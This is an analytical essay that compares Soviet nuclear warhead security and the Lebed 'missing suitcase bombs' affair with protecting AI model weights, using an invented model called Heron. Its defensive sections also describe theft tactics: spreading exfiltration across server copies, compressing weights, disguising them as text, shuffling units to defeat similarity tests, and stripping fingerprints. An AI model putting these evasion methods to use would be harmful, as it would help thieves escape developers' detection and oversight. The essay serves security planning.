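Developers describe their security mostly in general terms. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that more than one person had to approve access to its model weights, and that its research machines could by default connect only to approved internet destinations. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. They included two-person authorisation for access to the weights, restrictions on what software staff could run, and early limits on outgoing data. The company aimed them mainly at non-state attackers.

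These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3 list and fit Thiergart's estimate that most frontier developers are moving from SL2 into SL3. The descriptions come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have as little means of checking them as they had of checking Valynkin's.

### How fast a terabyte can leave

Because model weights are large files, a developer can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the building, preferably with hardware that an intruder can't reprogram. This defence depends less on trusting people. A thief would need about 13 minutes to send out one terabyte at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

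| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 20 months |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years |

RAND's SL4 limit applies to network connections, while its SL5 limit covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper.

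A limit on output works well for research. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to take out a terabyte, and an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months.

A busy public service needs far more capacity. Suppose that Heron's 80 running copies in the three cloud regions together send customers 10 megabytes of text per second, roughly the text of twenty novels. Connections that can carry that much could also carry Heron's one-terabyte compressed file in about 28 hours. If the developer applied RAND's SL4 limit instead, the service would use up its yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes in 83 minutes. Even if each of the 80 copies had its own allowance, the service would have to shut down within five days.

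This may explain the "heated debate" RAND reports over limits on outgoing data. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Both groups could be right if one was thinking of a laboratory and the other of a public service.

The developer could give each of the 80 copies its own limit of 1 megabit per second, which adds up to the same 10 megabytes per second. An intruder who controlled one copy would then need 93 days to take the whole file. But all 80 run the same software, so a flaw that lets him into one may well let him into the rest. If it did, he could take a different eightieth of the file from each and finish in 28 hours.

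The thief may not need the whole terabyte. Heron's compressed version uses one byte per weight, and storing each weight in half a byte would cut the transfer time to 14 hours, with some loss of quality. Since thieves may find ways to shrink the file further, RAND advises developers to assume that its effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size. On that assumption, the transfer would take less than three hours.

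In practice the thief would have to go more slowly, because if he used all the capacity, customers would stop getting answers and the developer would notice at once. With a tenth of the capacity he would need nearly 12 days, and with a hundredth about 116 days. The limit therefore protects a public service only if somebody also checks what passes through, for example by comparing the data that leaves with the answers customers have paid for. RAND recommends an alert for large amounts of output that people can't read, though a careful thief could disguise the weights as ordinary text.

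*SL5 Standard for AI Security* avoids the problem by closing its whole network to customers. Its limit on outgoing data assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where this is not true. It expects such models to be most valuable for research inside the company. That may be right, but developers today still sell model outputs to customers. For public services at SL5, RAND relies on special hardware that would release outputs but never weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example.

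A warhead can deter an enemy while locked in a bunker. Staff had to open the bunkers for maintenance, and Valynkin said that the smallest weapons needed new parts every few months, but the doors could stay shut between visits. Heron's developer can keep its backup vault and old checkpoints locked in much the same way, since hardly anyone needs them in a given week. The 80 copies that answer customers have to be running and connected to the outside, so locking them away would end the service.

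## Making a stolen weapon or a stolen copy unusable

Guards and limits on outgoing data can fail, so custodians also try to make whatever is stolen unusable. Soviet designers fitted many warheads with locks whose codes were held by someone other than the people holding the weapons. A developer can encrypt its weights and keep the key elsewhere. This is easy while the file is in storage but much harder once the model has to run.

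### Locks, codes and missing parts

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held elsewhere. De Andreis and Calogero report that every category of Soviet strategic weapon was generally believed to have one. Launch crews did not have the codes. Higher commanders would have sent them only with an order to fire. This was stricter than the American system, in which submarine crews had their enabling codes on board.

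According to Bruce Blair, whom De Andreis and Calogero quote, the locks on land-based missiles allowed a crew three tries at entering the codes before the system shut it out. If a code had 12 decimal digits, like the launch key Blair mentions, three random guesses would have a three-in-a-trillion chance of including the right code.

The Soviet Union also divided the authority to launch. From the early 1980s the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase that supplied part of the permission code. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the chief of the General Staff may have had access to all three briefcases for a day or two, in which case dividing the code gave little protection.

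Some Soviet weapons also had sensors that blocked detonation outside the intended flight. A bomb with such a sensor won't explode unless it has gone through the events of a normal drop, such as free fall and a change in air pressure. The sensor would be little help with nuclear mines, which were among the easiest weapons to steal, because soldiers carry them into place and there is no flight to measure.

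To disable a warhead before moving it, technicians probably removed its arming, fusing and firing mechanisms, which are outside the main casing and fairly easy to reach. A thief who ambushed a train would then also have had to find the missing parts. Sokov's 2002 study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies includes an unconfirmed report that the army kept some artillery shells half-assembled in peacetime, with the parts stored separately. Separate storage would have helped most if the parts were in different buildings.

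### How many old weapons had locks

The evidence on tactical weapons is less reassuring. De Andreis and Calogero cite one Russian source, the analyst A. A. Pikayev, who wrote that old tactical warheads had "unreliable mechanical blocking devices" or none at all. An article under Sokov's name for NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, also says that older tactical weapons lacked electronic locks, which made them more vulnerable to theft and unauthorised use.

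In his 2002 study, however, Sokov argues that most small portable devices probably had locks by the time the Soviet Union broke up. Locks came into use no later than the mid- to late 1970s. Warheads had to go back to the plant for a major overhaul at the end of their service life, and workers could have fitted a lock then. Strategic warheads reportedly had a service life of about 15 years. On the same schedule, a portable device built in 1970 would have gone back by 1985, and one built in 1976 by 1991.

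The dates show that the plants could have fitted locks, but Sokov cites no record that they did. The two accounts can both be true, since a weapon may have left the factory without a lock and received one later. The number that never received one matters, because even if 95 per cent of 15,000 tactical weapons had sound locks, 750 would not. Sokov also thinks that a lock makes unauthorised use difficult but not impossible.

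### Small weapons that needed new parts

Sokov also describes a barrier that did not depend on a lock. The weapons needed regular replacement of parts, as General Valynkin mentioned, and other sources put the interval at six months. By 2002, a device stolen in the early 1990s would have missed as many as 20 replacements. Sokov considers it nearly certain that such a device could no longer produce its intended explosive yield, and thinks it might produce no yield at all.

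Sokov does not know which components needed replacing, but suggests tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, or the generator that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a device loses only about 3 per cent of it in six months and 43 per cent in ten years. Tritium decay alone would explain a six-month schedule only if the designers had left very little margin, as he suspects they did. Careful engineers also replace parts well before they fail, so a missed service doesn't necessarily make a weapon useless.

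Valynkin had an obvious reason to say that a stolen bomb would soon stop working. Even if he was right, the fissile material would remain. About 0.03 per cent of plutonium-239 decays in ten years, and a thief could try to extract the plutonium for a cruder bomb or a device that scatters it.

### Giving the key only to approved software

An encrypted weights file has no equivalent of the three-try limit. A thief with his own copy can guess as often as he likes, so the protection depends on the length of the key. With a key of 256 bits, a common length, a machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A sensible thief would therefore try to steal the key instead.

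The developer therefore has to control which machines receive the key. The usual method is confidential computing, which processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company and a developer, describes how to do this for a model. In outline:

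1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage, while a separate key server holds the key.
2. A machine in the data centre starts the program that will run the model inside the protected environment. The machine's hardware computes hashes of that program and of the software beneath it.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing these hashes and a new public key, which the program has just created. This signed statement is called an attestation.
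4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the programs the developer has approved.
5. If they match, the server encrypts the weights' key so that only this program can open it, and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and starts answering users.

In newer systems, the protected environment includes the AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's current hardware encrypts the connections between the main processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another. The chips release session keys only after attestation succeeds.

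This would have prevented the worst part of the break-in at region B, where an engineer decrypted the invented model Heron onto a spare disk. The key server would have rejected his request because his fault-finding program was not on the approved list. He would also have found it harder to work out why the server was slow.

### Who holds the key

The key server can be in three places, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic find a drawback in each.

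| Where the key is | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for attestation | Someone who takes over the developer's cloud account can change the rules for releasing the key |
| The developer's own server | The cloud company has no control over it | Hard to build securely, and requests may cross the internet |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Hard to store the key so that it survives a restart |

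RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements in effect call for the third arrangement. The first has the same weakness as the Soviet briefcases, because one person may be able to obtain every permission.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest disconnecting the key server until somebody needs it. That would suit Heron's backup vault, which the developer might open once a year, much better than the public service. If the 80 copies in the cloud regions each restart twice a day, one of them needs a key every nine minutes on average, and a person approving that many requests would soon stop reading them.

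De Andreis and Calogero describe a similar tension in nuclear command, where every obstacle to unauthorised use also delays authorised use. Soviet leaders generally accepted the delay, which was easier for them than it is for an AI company because a missile crew might go a whole career without needing its codes.

### Where the weights have to be readable

Chips can't ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights, so the program has to decrypt them first. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not ready for the scale and speed that AI models need. The weights' safety therefore depends on the protected hardware, and recent research has found several limits to its protection.

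The clearest limit is physical access. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks that could extract secrets from protected machines. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the danger, both require the attacker to install a device inside the machine, and a full fix means redesigning part of the processor. A well-guarded data centre is therefore much safer than an unguarded one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used system, explains that the design assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically.

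This is a serious problem for the copy of Heron at the bank. The developer has no guards there, so it would like to rely on the hardware more there than anywhere else, but the bank's staff can open the machine whenever they like. In the cloud regions, the cloud company's guards protect the machines, although the developer still has to trust the company.

An intruder may also succeed without touching the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of Nvidia's system, points out that the protected environment on the main processor sets up the AI chip, so an attacker who gets into that environment effectively defeats the chip's protection too. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor in this way. It also warns that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract data, which current systems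 have no mechanism to prevent.

Attestation proves only which code a machine loaded, so it can't detect a mistake in the approved program. If engineers later find a flaw, they have to remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise an intruder can run the old program, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw, a risk similar to that of an old shell with an unreliable lock.

Weak encryption on model weights is also harder to replace than a weak lock on a warhead. A Soviet plant could fit a better lock when a warhead came back for overhaul, but a developer can't change the encryption on a stolen copy. The thief can keep the file for years, hoping to steal the key or benefit from a breakthrough in code-breaking. In the region B example, the developer destroyed the key to the stolen file, so the thief can only hope for a breakthrough.

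Confidential computing is still useful despite these limits. Without it, a dishonest administrator or an intruder with the right account may be able to copy readable weights from a machine's memory. Having to tamper with hardware or find a flaw in the protected system will stop many criminals and insiders, but probably not the strongest states. The experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked adoption of confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI includes it in a framework for AI computing.

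### Hardware that never releases the weights

A more ambitious proposal is a device from which nobody, including its owner, can take the weights. *AI Security Priorities* calls it a secure weight module. The model would run entirely inside a tamper-resistant case, which would accept questions and return answers. Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant devices, but those do fairly simple calculations, while a weight module would need the power of a full AI chip.

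The module's main advantage is simplicity. An ordinary protected machine relies on dozens of components, and a failure in any one can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy data. It would keep the weights in one part of its memory and users' text in another, with fixed connections between them. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. If somebody tried to open the case, the module could erase its contents, destroying one copy of the model.

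Nobody has yet built the complete module, and it is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by the strongest states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Chip makers also need years to add new security features to their designs, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* urges AI companies to involve them early.

For Heron, the developer would have to replace all 640 chips that serve the public with modules. It could not use the proposed modules for training or in the research cluster, because they only run finished models, and researchers need to examine and change the weights. A thief would then presumably focus on the training and research sites.

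The module would not prevent distillation either, because it would still give answers. Its designers could make it return less information with each answer or watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but *AI Security Priorities* treats distillation as an unsolved problem. Permissive action links avoided this problem because a locked warhead gave nothing useful to someone with physical access to it.

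### How a stolen copy ages

Weights don't decay, so Heron's trillion numbers will be unchanged ten years after a theft, and the thief won't need a plant to replace any parts. The weights may become less valuable to a competitor as better models appear, but, as Nevo pointed out, an old model can still do harm.

If a rival company whose models are two years behind the developer's stole Heron, it would catch up at once. If both companies then continued at their old pace, the rival would build its own model as good as Heron within two years, after which the stolen copy would give it no further advantage. But the rival could use Heron to speed up its own research and keep part of the gain permanently. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead.

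Stealing a model's weights may add less to a thief's ability to cause harm once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because he could download those instead. The danger remains, and many more people can then cause the same harm.

Better defences could reduce the harm a stolen model does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching vulnerable software in critical infrastructure. A stolen model that is good at finding software flaws would become less dangerous if newer models had already found and fixed those flaws. This works only where people install the patches, and it would do little against a model that explains how to make a poison.

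An old nuclear device may no longer explode, however vulnerable the target is, whereas an old model still works, so protection against it has to come from changes outside the model.

### Chips, code and skill

A thief with readable weights still needs chips to run them, and Heron's compressed version needs eight. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, one copy would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. Running 80 copies, as the developer does for the public, would cost nearly $17 million a year. These costs would deter most hobbyists and anyone hoping to compete for the developer's customers on a small budget, but a criminal group that needs one copy for a week would pay only about $4,000.

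Renting chips is risky for a thief because the cloud company has his payment details and may notice what he is running. A cautious thief might buy chips instead, which costs far more upfront. A state can presumably use chips it already owns.

A thief also needs code that fits the model's architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend encrypting the architecture along with the weights, so that he can't just read it. This is worth doing, although RAND thought he might work out the architecture from the weights, and free software for running published models gives him a starting point.

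The skills needed to work with a stolen model are not especially rare, because many engineers have practised on similar published ones. Someone who stole a locked Soviet mine would have had much more trouble finding help because, according to Sokov, there was very little expertise in such weapons outside Russia.

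## Investigating a report that something is missing

Locks and missing parts limit what a thief can do with a stolen weapon, but a custodian may not know whether one has been stolen. Sometimes the only sign is a claim that is hard to confirm or dismiss. The best-known claim about Soviet weapons came from Alexander Lebed, a retired Russian general who said in 1997 that he had been unable to find dozens of portable nuclear devices. Nobody has shown that any were lost, but the Russian government never gave outsiders a way to check. An AI company could face a similar problem if someone claimed to have its weights.

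### The commission of 1996

In 1995 several Russian newspapers reported that separatist fighters in Chechnya might have small nuclear weapons. By late June 1996 Lebed was secretary of Russia's Security Council, which advises the president. *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?* (Parrish, 1997) reports that a commission under Lebed's deputy, Vladimir Denisov, began work on 23 July. The commission had to find out whether the armed forces had such weapons in their active arsenal, interview specialists who had trained with them, and judge whether anyone could make similar ones illegally.

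By September they had concluded that no Russian military unit held any of the devices and that all of them were in "appropriate" storage. Denisov said he could not be certain about former Soviet units in other republics, including Ukraine, Georgia and the Baltic states. In mid-October President Yeltsin dismissed Lebed, and Denisov lost his post too. Sublette (2002), in a history of the affair, writes that Lebed admitted he had only preliminary results by then.

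The commission had less than three months. The 12th GUMO estimated that a full audit took two to three weeks, so the commission probably had time to count the devices in the 12th GUMO's depots. Tracing devices that had left the depots would have taken longer if the plants that dismantled warheads kept their own records, as Sokov suspects.

### How 48 found became 48 missing

In May 1997 Lebed met privately with six members of the US Congress in Moscow. Curt Weldon, who led the delegation, recalled him saying that he had been told to account for 132 suitcase-sized devices and could find only 48, which left 84 unaccounted for. A State Department cable about the same meeting gave the total as 100.

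The claim became public in September, when Lebed told the American television programme 60 Minutes that more than 100 of an estimated 250 devices were missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Deny Claims Of Missing Nuclear Weapons*. The day after the broadcast, he told a Russian news agency that he had not had time to find out how many there were. In October he said there might have been 100, or 500.

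Other people then added to the confusion. Reeves (1997), in *Some of our nuclear bombs are missing, Lebed tells the West*, wrote that the Russian military could not account for 48 of the 132, but 48 was the number found. Weldon made the same mistake in a speech two years later. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that more than a dozen out of 100 were missing.

| Date | Source | Devices built | Missing |
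|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Lebed, according to Weldon | 132 | 84 |
| 5 September 1997 | Reeves | 132 | 48 |
| 7 September 1997 | Lebed on 60 Minutes | 250 | more than 100 |
| 2 October 1997 | Lebed on MSNBC | 100 to 500 | no figure |
| 3 October 1997 | RFE/RL | 100 | more than a dozen |
| October 1999 | Weldon, in Sublette | 132 | 48 |

Lebed was inconsistent about what had happened to the devices, as well as about the numbers. He told 60 Minutes that he did not know whether they had been destroyed, stored, sold or stolen. If a plant had dismantled them, or if they were in a depot his commission had not visited, only the records were wrong. But in the same interview he said they were "not under the control of the armed forces", which he could not have known without ruling out storage.

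Lebed's critics pointed out that he wanted to be president and needed publicity. Weldon replied that the Americans had asked for the meeting, that no journalists attended, and that the story came out only because Weldon had to publish a report on his trip. Parrish accepts this account but notes that an experienced politician might prefer a quiet leak to a press release. Lebed may also simply have believed what he said.

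### Yablokov's hidden stockpile

Later in September the Russian ecologist Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to Yeltsin, gave a reason why the military might be unable to find the devices. Kudrik (1997), writing for the environmental group Bellona, summarises a letter in which Yablokov said that the KGB had ordered them in the 1970s and that they had never belonged to the defence ministry.

Yablokov repeated the claim to a committee of Congress on 2 October. According to the excerpts published as *Testimony of Dr. Alexie Yablokov* (1997), his evidence was a conversation some years earlier with a man who told him, "I made it." He was "absolutely sure" that somebody had made such devices, but not sure that they still existed. When Weldon asked whether the people he had spoken to were worried about who controlled the devices, he said he had never heard of a problem with control. His testimony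 therefore supports Lebed's claim that the devices had existed, but provides almost no evidence about whether any were missing.

In January 1996 a senior adviser to Yeltsin had also told William Potter, an American specialist on nuclear proliferation, that the KGB had acquired small nuclear devices which never appeared in any inventory. Potter did not name the adviser, who may have relied on the same people as Yablokov, so it would be risky to count this as independent confirmation. The adviser also said the KGB acquired the devices in the late 1970s and early 1980s, whereas Yablokov said it was at the beginning of the 1970s.

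General Valynkin of the 12th GUMO answered that his directorate received every nuclear weapon straight from the production line and that a separate line for the KGB was impossible. Sokov, in his 2002 study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, adds that the weapons were meant for blowing up targets behind enemy lines at the start of a war, which was a job for the army's special forces. The KGB set up its first special forces unit only in 1974, to rescue hostages. Sokov's argument is reasonable, though secret services sometimes acquire things that do not fit their official duties.

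### Denying that the weapons existed

The Russian government at first denied only that it had lost anything. The prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, said the armed forces had every nuclear weapon under reliable control. Within three weeks officials were denying that the devices had ever existed. Valynkin said such weapons "were never produced", and the minister of atomic energy agreed. A general on the defence staff said a nuclear device would weigh at least about 200 kilograms.

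Parrish shows that some of these arguments were plainly wrong. Valynkin had said that not even the United States could afford such small weapons, but it had deployed about 300 portable demolition charges. The same type of warhead also fitted into a 23-kilogram projectile. Ivan Rybkin, Lebed's successor, reported that a search of the Security Council's records had found no documents about portable devices, although a commission under Lebed had spent the summer of 1996 looking for such devices.

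In November, according to *Lebed stokes up fears over Russia's suitcase A-bombs* (Reeves, 1997), Lebed named a land version, the RA-115, and an underwater version, the RA-115-01, each weighing 30 kilograms. A month later, Weldon asked the Russian defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, about the devices. In *Comments on Russia's Atomic Suitcase Bombs*, a set of interviews by the American documentary programme Frontline, Weldon says that Sergeyev admitted Russia had built them and promised to destroy them all by 2000. Weldon is the only source for this conversation, but the admission fits details that appeared in Russian newspapers in 2004.

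The blanket denials probably did more harm than silence would have. They don't show that any device was missing, but they kept officials from refuting Lebed properly, because a ministry that had denied the weapons ever existed couldn't say how many it had built, how many it had dismantled and where the rest were.

### Left abroad, assembled abroad or lost in Russia

Denisov had suggested that some devices might have stayed in other republics, or that someone might have assembled a few there from parts. Sokov examined both possibilities and added a third, theft inside Russia.

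He thought it unlikely that any of the weapons had stayed abroad. The 12th GUMO's troops kept their discipline longer than most of the army, and would probably have noticed a loss as they emptied the depots. In Ukraine, officers also compared serial numbers with the logs in Moscow. His argument relied partly on an early date for most of the removals. He later revised that date to a time when the army was under more strain, so this part of the argument is weaker than it looked in 2002.

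The reports that Chechens had bought devices in the Baltic states were poor evidence. Parrish traced several of them to a single article in *Soldier of Fortune*, an American magazine for enthusiasts of mercenary warfare. A Russian newspaper printed a detailed design with the wrong element in the part that starts the chain reaction. Even Lebed said the story that prompted his inquiry had turned out to be false. The one chance to check directly came in 1994 when, according to an unattributed account that Parrish repeats, the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev told the US government that he had two tactical weapons. The Americans sent an undercover team to see them, but it left after nobody produced any.

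Sokov considered assembly abroad the least believable possibility, because the Soviet Union had designed and built its warheads only in Russia. A group with stolen plutonium would have found it easier to make a crude, bulky bomb than a miniature one.

A theft inside Russia is harder to dismiss. In the early 1990s depots were too full, trains were carrying large numbers of warheads, and the people guarding them were getting poorer. Workers at the dismantling plants, which were in large cities and lacked military discipline, might have stolen components. Sokov wrote that it was hard to be confident anyone would have noticed a theft at the time. He still considered a loss improbable, mainly because no terrorist group had used such a device or credibly threatened to.

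The absence of an explosion is weaker evidence than Sokov suggests, because he also argues that a stolen device would soon have stopped working without new parts. Even if one had been stolen, it would probably not have exploded. The lack of any credible threat is better evidence, since Chechen fighters had good reason to frighten Moscow and in 1995 settled for burying radioactive caesium in a park. His conclusion seems right, but it is a judgement about what probably happened and is not supported by a count of the weapons.

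### Why the argument never ended

In 2002 Sokov did not know who had served on Denisov's commission, or whether its members had looked at any weapons. Denisov had admitted that the commission was disbanded early. If the members had only read records, a missing page alone might have explained a missing entry.

Two years later Denisov gave a different account, according to an update Sokov wrote for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He said that the commission had finished its work and matched the records to the actual weapons, which its members "counted on fingers". If true, this would account for every device on the commission's list. But he said it soon after an Arab newspaper reported a sale of Ukrainian bombs to al-Qaeda, when Russian and Ukrainian officials were denying the story. His new account is also hard to reconcile with his earlier statements, and no outsider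 could check it.

Lebed's shortfall could have an innocent explanation. In the Frontline interviews, Matthew Bunn, an American specialist in nuclear security, imagines a young guard who looks in one log book, sees that 70 of 100 weapons are gone, and forgets that another book records their shipment to a dismantling plant. Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of Russia's missile forces, thought training dummies might have misled the commission, according to a 2007 report in the Lawrence Journal-World. Both explanations are plausible, but neither man had seen the commission's papers.

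American officials had to rely mostly on Russian assurances. General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Frontline that a Russian commander had shown him a computer that tracked weapons by serial number. The Russians also told him that the small devices were in the same accounting system, and he believed them. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush asked Vladimir Putin whether Russia could account for all its nuclear material and got a more cautious answer. The Washington Times (2007) quotes the memoir of George Tenet, then head of the CIA, who wrote that Putin was confident about everything "under his watch". Putin became president at the end of 1999, so his answer did not cover the years that worried people most.

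### How to check a claim of loss

The mistakes in the Lebed affair suggest an order of work for anyone who has to investigate a similar claim:

1. Fix the list. Decide which type of item is in question, on what date, and how many there should have been. Lebed kept changing the total, so nobody could tell what would count as an answer.
2. Reconcile the separate records. Compare what the depots, the plants and any other holder have written down, and follow each item from one set to the next.
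3. Inspect the items. Go to the places on the list and check serial numbers, then test whether the objects are genuine.
4. Publish what can be shown. Say how many items the investigators saw, how many they know about only from records, and how many they can't explain.

Suppose a list has 132 devices and inspectors find 48 in the depots, leaving 84 missing. The plants' logs show that workers dismantled 60 of these and that another 14 are waiting in a store at the plant, where inspectors then find all 14. The last ten entries turn out to be training dummies that a clerk put on the wrong list. All 84 are now accounted for, and inspectors have seen 62 real weapons. The 60 dismantled ones are less certain because the logs are the only evidence for them, and it would be misleading to report the result without mentioning this.

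The order matters because each step limits what can go wrong in the next. If inspectors visit depots before anyone has settled the list of weapons, they can count every weapon correctly and still not know how many there should be.

### If someone claims to have Heron

Suppose an anonymous seller says he has the weights of Heron, the invented model with 32 stored copies in seven places. The developer first has to establish whether he means the full model, the compressed version, a late checkpoint or the bank's fine-tuned version, which greatly reduces the number of places to investigate. Staff then compare the developer's ledger with the records of the cloud companies and the bank, looking for reads and outgoing transfers, because theft would leave all 32 copies in place.

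The developer also needs to ask the seller for proof, as the Americans asked Dudayev. Without buying the file, staff can choose 100 positions at random among Heron's trillion weights and ask for the values there. Even someone who could guess each value correctly one time in twenty would have a chance of about 1 in 10¹³⁰ of getting them all right. A correct answer would therefore prove that the seller can read the weights or knows somebody who can. If the seller refuses, they may still have the weights, because a real thief may not want to negotiate.

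In both leaks RAND counted, the files were public, which made the first part of the investigation easier. Whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA weights posted them on the forum 4chan through BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also helps distribute it. Because the approved researchers had all received the same files, a matching hash could show that the posted weights were Meta's but not which researcher had leaked them.

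The Mistral case in January 2024 took more investigation. An unknown user uploaded a compressed model called "miqu" to Hugging Face without saying where it came from. Other users noticed that it expected instructions in Mistral's format and answered much like a model that Mistral offered only as a service. They could not be sure until Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later. He blamed an employee of a customer, but did not explain whether the company had used the watermark to identify that customer.

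### Comparing the weights

If a suspect file's hash does not match the original's, investigators have to compare the numbers themselves. A simple measure for two lists of weights, *a* and *b*, is

similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 if the lists are identical. For a million weights from each of two unrelated models, it will usually be between −0.002 and 0.002, because the products are as often negative as positive and nearly cancel. If a thief fine-tunes Heron so that each weight changes at random by about a tenth of its typical size, the similarity is still 0.995, so there is no real risk of confusing the fine-tuned copy with an unrelated model.

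A thief who expects this test can easily defeat it. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order does not matter as long as the next layer expects the same order. If he shuffles the units and adjusts the next layer to match, the model gives exactly the same answers, but its measured similarity to the original drops to nearly zero. To counter this, investigators can pair each unit in the suspect model with the most similar unit in the original before they compare the two.

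Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests of whether two models are related in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair. Another of their tests compares how the units inside two models respond, and it still worked when they disguised one model or retrained individual layers from scratch. This is strong evidence that a thief would struggle to hide a model's origin from investigators who can obtain its weights.

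The tests can show that one model was derived from another, but not that anyone stole it. Mensch said that Mistral had built the leaked model, "miqu", by further training Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. A comparison would therefore have linked "miqu" to Meta, although the leaked file was Mistral's. Before accusing anyone of theft, a developer has to rule out the possibility that both models were built from the same earlier model.

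### Comparing behaviour

Investigators can often only send questions to a suspicious service and read the replies. They can compare the mistakes and odd phrases in those replies with Heron's, but a model distilled from Heron will share many of them. Similar behaviour may therefore mean that the service runs Heron, or a different model trained on Heron's outputs.

A developer can prepare for this by training secret responses into its model. For example, Heron might answer a meaningless question with one particular word. If there are ten such questions, and an unrelated model has a one in a thousand chance of giving each secret answer, the chance that it gives at least five is about one in four trillion. A suspect model would therefore still be a convincing match even if the thief's fine-tuning had wiped out half of the responses. A distilled model is unlikely to learn these responses, since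 ordinary customers don't ask those questions.

### Marks that identify the recipient

Slight changes to a few weights can show which recipient an exact copy came from, but further training may blur them. A mark spread over many weights is sturdier. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida et al., 2017) describes how to hide a string of bits this way. To read each bit, the owner multiplies the weights by secret numbers and adds up the results, and a positive total means 1 while a negative total means 0. During training, the program adjusts the weights until every total has the right sign.

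Because each bit of the mark depends on so many weights, changing some of them rarely flips it. Uchida and colleagues could still read the whole mark after removing 65 per cent of the weights. However, they used small image-recognition models and did not aim their changes at the mark.

Secret responses can identify recipients in the same way if each recipient's version has its own set. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues added 24,576 such responses to a model with eight billion weights without making it noticeably worse, and the responses survived ordinary fine-tuning. Large numbers help because recipients can work together. If someone at the bank and someone in cloud region A compared their copies of Heron, the differences would point to the marks. The developer can make such comparisons less useful by giving recipients overlapping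 sets, so that some responses are the same in both copies.

Marks do much worse against a determined opponent. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and another group of colleagues attacked ten recent schemes of this kind and got past all of them while keeping the model useful. Whoever runs a stolen model controls its inputs and outputs, so he can, for instance, block strange questions or alter suspicious replies. A mark is therefore likely to catch a careless customer like the one Mensch described, but much less likely to catch an intelligence service.

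Even a mark that survives identifies only the copy that leaked, not the person responsible. If a file with the bank's mark appears online, a bank employee may have leaked it, an intruder may have taken it from the bank's servers, or someone at the developer may have leaked the version prepared for the bank. Investigators need the ledger and the bank's records to establish which happened.

### No file to test, or one of many

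All these methods require either a copy of the file to hash and compare or replies from the model to study. A state that steals Heron for its own research has no reason to post the file, sell it or let strangers ask it questions. The developer would then have to rely on traces of the break-in, which a skilled intruder may have removed.

A claim that such a theft has happened is therefore even harder to refute than Lebed's. In principle, Russian officials could have opened every bunker and shown an inspector all the devices on a full list. Heron's developer could show an inspector all 32 stored copies without making the claim any less credible. It can truthfully say only that its logs cover certain routes and dates, and that staff found no unexplained reads or transfers in them. A statement that there is no evidence of a theft is much weaker if the logs go back only 30 days.

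Finding the stolen file also leaves open whether other copies exist. If the police seize a disk with Heron on it, they learn that the theft was real and may learn who did it and when, but the thief may already have made ten more copies.

Once a match is certain, the developer should assume that further copies exist. It still needs to finish the inquiry so that it can close the route the thief used and find out which version he has, because an early checkpoint is far less dangerous than the finished model. It can also publish the hash of the stolen file, which reveals nothing about the weights and lets hosting sites block exact copies automatically.

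## Proving the inventory to another country or an auditor

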